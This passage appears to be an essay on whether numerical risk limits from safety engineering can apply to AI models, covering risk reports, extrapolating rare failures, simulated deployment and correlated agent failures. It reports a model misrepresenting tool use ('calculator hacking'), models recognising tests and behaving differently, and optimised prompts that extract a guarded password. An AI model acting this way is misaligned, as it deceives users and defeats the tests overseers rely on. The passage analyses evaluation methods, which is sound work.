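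Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, which it describes as quantifying risk, but it expresses the overall levels in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial run, rated the risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The February 2026 report rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on that risk and concluded that the report did not adequately support the rating.

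Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. A cybersecurity blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that Anthropic revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens conversations for dangerous content. A hardware engineer would call this a hidden failure. If such a gap completely disabled a safeguard for eleven months out of two years, the safeguard's average PFD over that period would be at least 0.46, however well it had performed in tests.

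### No single function, and few countable failures

A general-purpose model has no single safety function to which a budget could apply. A regulator could instead set a limit for one narrow harm, such as attacks with chlorine gas made from a model's instructions. The conversion used for detectors would then become

F = D × M × C

where D is the number of attempts a year to obtain instructions for an attack, M is the chance that the model gives usable ones, and C is the chance that they lead to an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

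Suppose D is 1,000 and tests show that M is 0.001, so the model gives one would-be attacker a year usable instructions. If experts put C anywhere between one in a million and one in 1,000, the annual probability of an attack has the same range. Measuring M more precisely would hardly narrow it. C depends on the attacker's skill, other sources of information and the police, and there are too few attacks to estimate C from records.

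The same difficulty is much smaller for cars, because police and insurers count collisions. Some harms from AI are not events that anyone could count. For example, Anthropic's threshold for misaligned models concerns sabotage that would substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. An investigator might find the sabotage but could not observe how much it had changed those odds.

Wrong outputs are easier to count. The argument that a repeated input always produces the same error applies to the frozen networks in cameras, but not to chatbots, whose output is usually partly random. A chatbot may refuse a request 999 times and comply on the thousandth, so a single request has a meaningful failure probability. Researchers use this property to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test.

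### Extrapolating from the worst test results

Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models answer billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to bridge that gap by measuring how close each test request comes to producing a failure. For each request, they estimate the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score,

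ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and assume that among the highest scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of requests with a score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, gives reasons to expect such a straight line for many distributions. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The highest score to expect among n requests is roughly the one that a share of 1/n exceeds:

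ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

(Jones and colleagues print the opposite sign before b, but this form follows from their previous line.) Each tenfold increase in n moves the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability closer to zero by the same proportion. Suppose, for example, that the highest elicitation probability is one in a million among 100 requests and one in 10,000 among 1,000 requests.

| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
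|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | test |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | test |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 | forecast |

A model that handles many requests can also fail even if none of them is especially dangerous. If 500,000 requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing harmful instructions, the chance that at least one does is 39%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. The average error was a factor of about 50. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that were not within a factor of ten were off by a factor of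 at least 3,000 on average, though mostly on very small probabilities.

A forecast within a factor of ten can still be off by a whole SIL, but it is far more informative than a test with no failures, which doesn't show how close the model came to failing. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and always drew the test and deployment data from the same distribution. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt their requests to the model, which would make the two distributions differ.

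### When the extrapolation is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, work out why the forecasts miss. They divide the error into four parts:

forecast − actual worst score = T + C − G + remainder

T comes from fitting a line to a few top-ranked scores. On average it is positive for almost any test size an engineer would choose, so forecasts tend to be too high, which is the safer direction. C comes from curvature in the tail. If very high scores are rarer than the straight line implies, C raises the forecast further, and if they are more common, C lowers it.

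G, the dangerous part, appears when a rare, high-risk kind of request occurs in use but not in the test. If such requests make up 0.15% of the total, a test of 100 requests has an 86% chance of containing none, while a deployment with 2,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. When the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary requests.

Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrate this with a small language model that is given a password and told not to reveal it. Most of the requests use ordinary tricks, but a few contain text that a computer has optimised to extract the password. In one illustrative run, the forecast leak probability for the worst request, based on the scores, was about 35%, while the actual probability was about 93%.

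Their remedy is to train the model until its failures follow the line. At first, this often made models more predictable by making them fail more, so the researchers blocked training changes that would increase the risk. In the main password experiment, the squared forecast error then fell about sixtyfold, and the worst leak probability also fell. The training included the same kinds of optimised attack as the final test, though with different passwords, so the result is not evidence that the method would protect against undiscovered kinds of attack. The experiments also used small models and artificial rare cases.

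### Forecasting ordinary failures from real conversations

For more common failures, a developer does not need to extrapolate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI developed. OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes identifying details and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then labels the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) presents the method as an addition to the company's pre-release safety review.

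The operational profile is the hardest thing to learn for many safety functions, but a company with millions of users has a sample of it in its records. The sample in this study left out business customers, API users and conversations with attached files. Misbehaviour rates also varied over time. For a typical category, the rate varied more while one model was in service than between models, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this.

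Across three releases, the forecast and actual rates correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation usually predicted the direction of the change. In the categories where Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and the tests in 7.

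The simulation did less well against a very simple baseline, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the two methods were about equally accurate overall. The simulation was better in only 11 of 20 categories, though it was better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this gap to differences between the simulated and real software environments. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold.

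The method is likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but it would occur about 100 times in a billion real conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, but old conversations may contain nothing that would trigger a failure involving a new ability.

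Outsiders can partly check such forecasts. On its alignment blog, OpenAI recommends WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to researchers without access to private records. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. A regulator could use WildChat to detect a forecast that was wrong by a factor of ten, but it doesn't cover the longer tasks that AI agents carry out with software tools.

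### Tests that models can recognise

Unlike a valve, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested, because its input can reveal that it is in a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether its own recorded conversations came from a test or from real use.

| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoned unprompted about being in an alignment test |
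|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |

The last column better indicates whether awareness affects a test, because it counts cases in which the model raised the matter unprompted. It is still only indirect evidence that the model would have acted differently in real use.

A failure-free test can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises some of the cases as tests. Suppose a model completes 299 test cases without a failure, which would normally support an upper limit of 1% on its failure rate at 95% confidence. If it recognises 27% of the cases and always behaves well in those, only about 219 count as evidence about real use, and the limit rises to 1.4%. If it recognises 99%, only three count, and the limit is 63%. Adding more tests of the same kind would not lower the limit if the model recognised all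 the added ones.

Simulated deployment avoids much of this because its conversations come from real users. It is harder to do for agents, whose tasks depend on files and live services. In a study of coding tasks by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the software tools. That model had access to the original code and records of earlier tool use. A model asked to pick the real recording from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. This result covers only one model, and a more capable one might be able to tell them apart.

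### Failures shared between copies

Estimating failure rates from tests also requires failures to be roughly independent. Copies of a model have the same weights, so a request that makes one fail is likely to make the others fail, and the model itself becomes a common cause of failure. Copies that work together can also influence one another, and Wisakanto and colleagues warn that the risks from interacting AI systems are hard to predict by analysing each system alone.

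An engineer who tests a network of 256 agents therefore can't treat them as 256 separate trials. If the results of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then n agents are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones for estimating an average rate. With ρ at 0.1, chosen for illustration, 256 agents are worth about ten. A test of agents working alone would be misleading in another way, because it would miss any failure that one agent picks up from another. The natural unit for a test is a whole network on a whole task, and there are far fewer of those to observe.

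### Whether an unverifiable number helps

Supporters of numerical thresholds can reply that safety engineers already use figures that nobody can verify by testing, such as aviation's one in a billion when applied to flight software. Engineers still use these figures to decide how many backup systems to install and how strictly to develop the software. A limit on catastrophic AI risk could similarly help a company decide how strong its safeguards should be, even if it could not prove that it met the limit.

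Numbers can also make disagreements easier to resolve. Two assessors who both call a risk "low" may have very different probabilities in mind. If they write down D, M and C for the chlorine example, they may find that they agree about the model and disagree only about what an attacker could do with the instructions. Koessler and colleagues add that companies already accept some risk whenever they release a model, usually without stating how much.

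The comparison with aviation is weaker than it looks, though. The reliability of an aircraft's software may be unproven, but its designer also has measured failure rates for hardware, prescribed development methods and decades of accident investigations. A company estimating the risk of a biological attack has little of this. If the plausible estimates run from one in a million to one in 1,000 and the threshold is one in 100,000, whether the model passes depends on which assumptions the company chooses. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. That would reduce bias, but the regulators and assessors would lack the same data.

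Stating the risk in words does not remove the difficulty either, as METR's criticism of "very low" shows. For catastrophic risks, numerical estimates are therefore better used indirectly, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, and published with their ranges and assumptions. The evidence is too weak to justify using them as a pass mark.

For narrow and frequent failures, a regulator could set a numerical limit. If a company checks 300,000 representative replies and finds no case of a particular misbehaviour, the failure-free formula supports a rate of at most one in 100,000, provided the labels are reliable and the replies are independent. The company could also publish its forecast before release and the measured rate afterwards, as Williams and colleagues propose, so that outsiders could judge its forecasts. A good record would justify more trust in its next forecast of a common failure.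 It would provide little evidence about a failure that occurs once in a billion conversations, because the company would have no record of forecasts for failures that rare.
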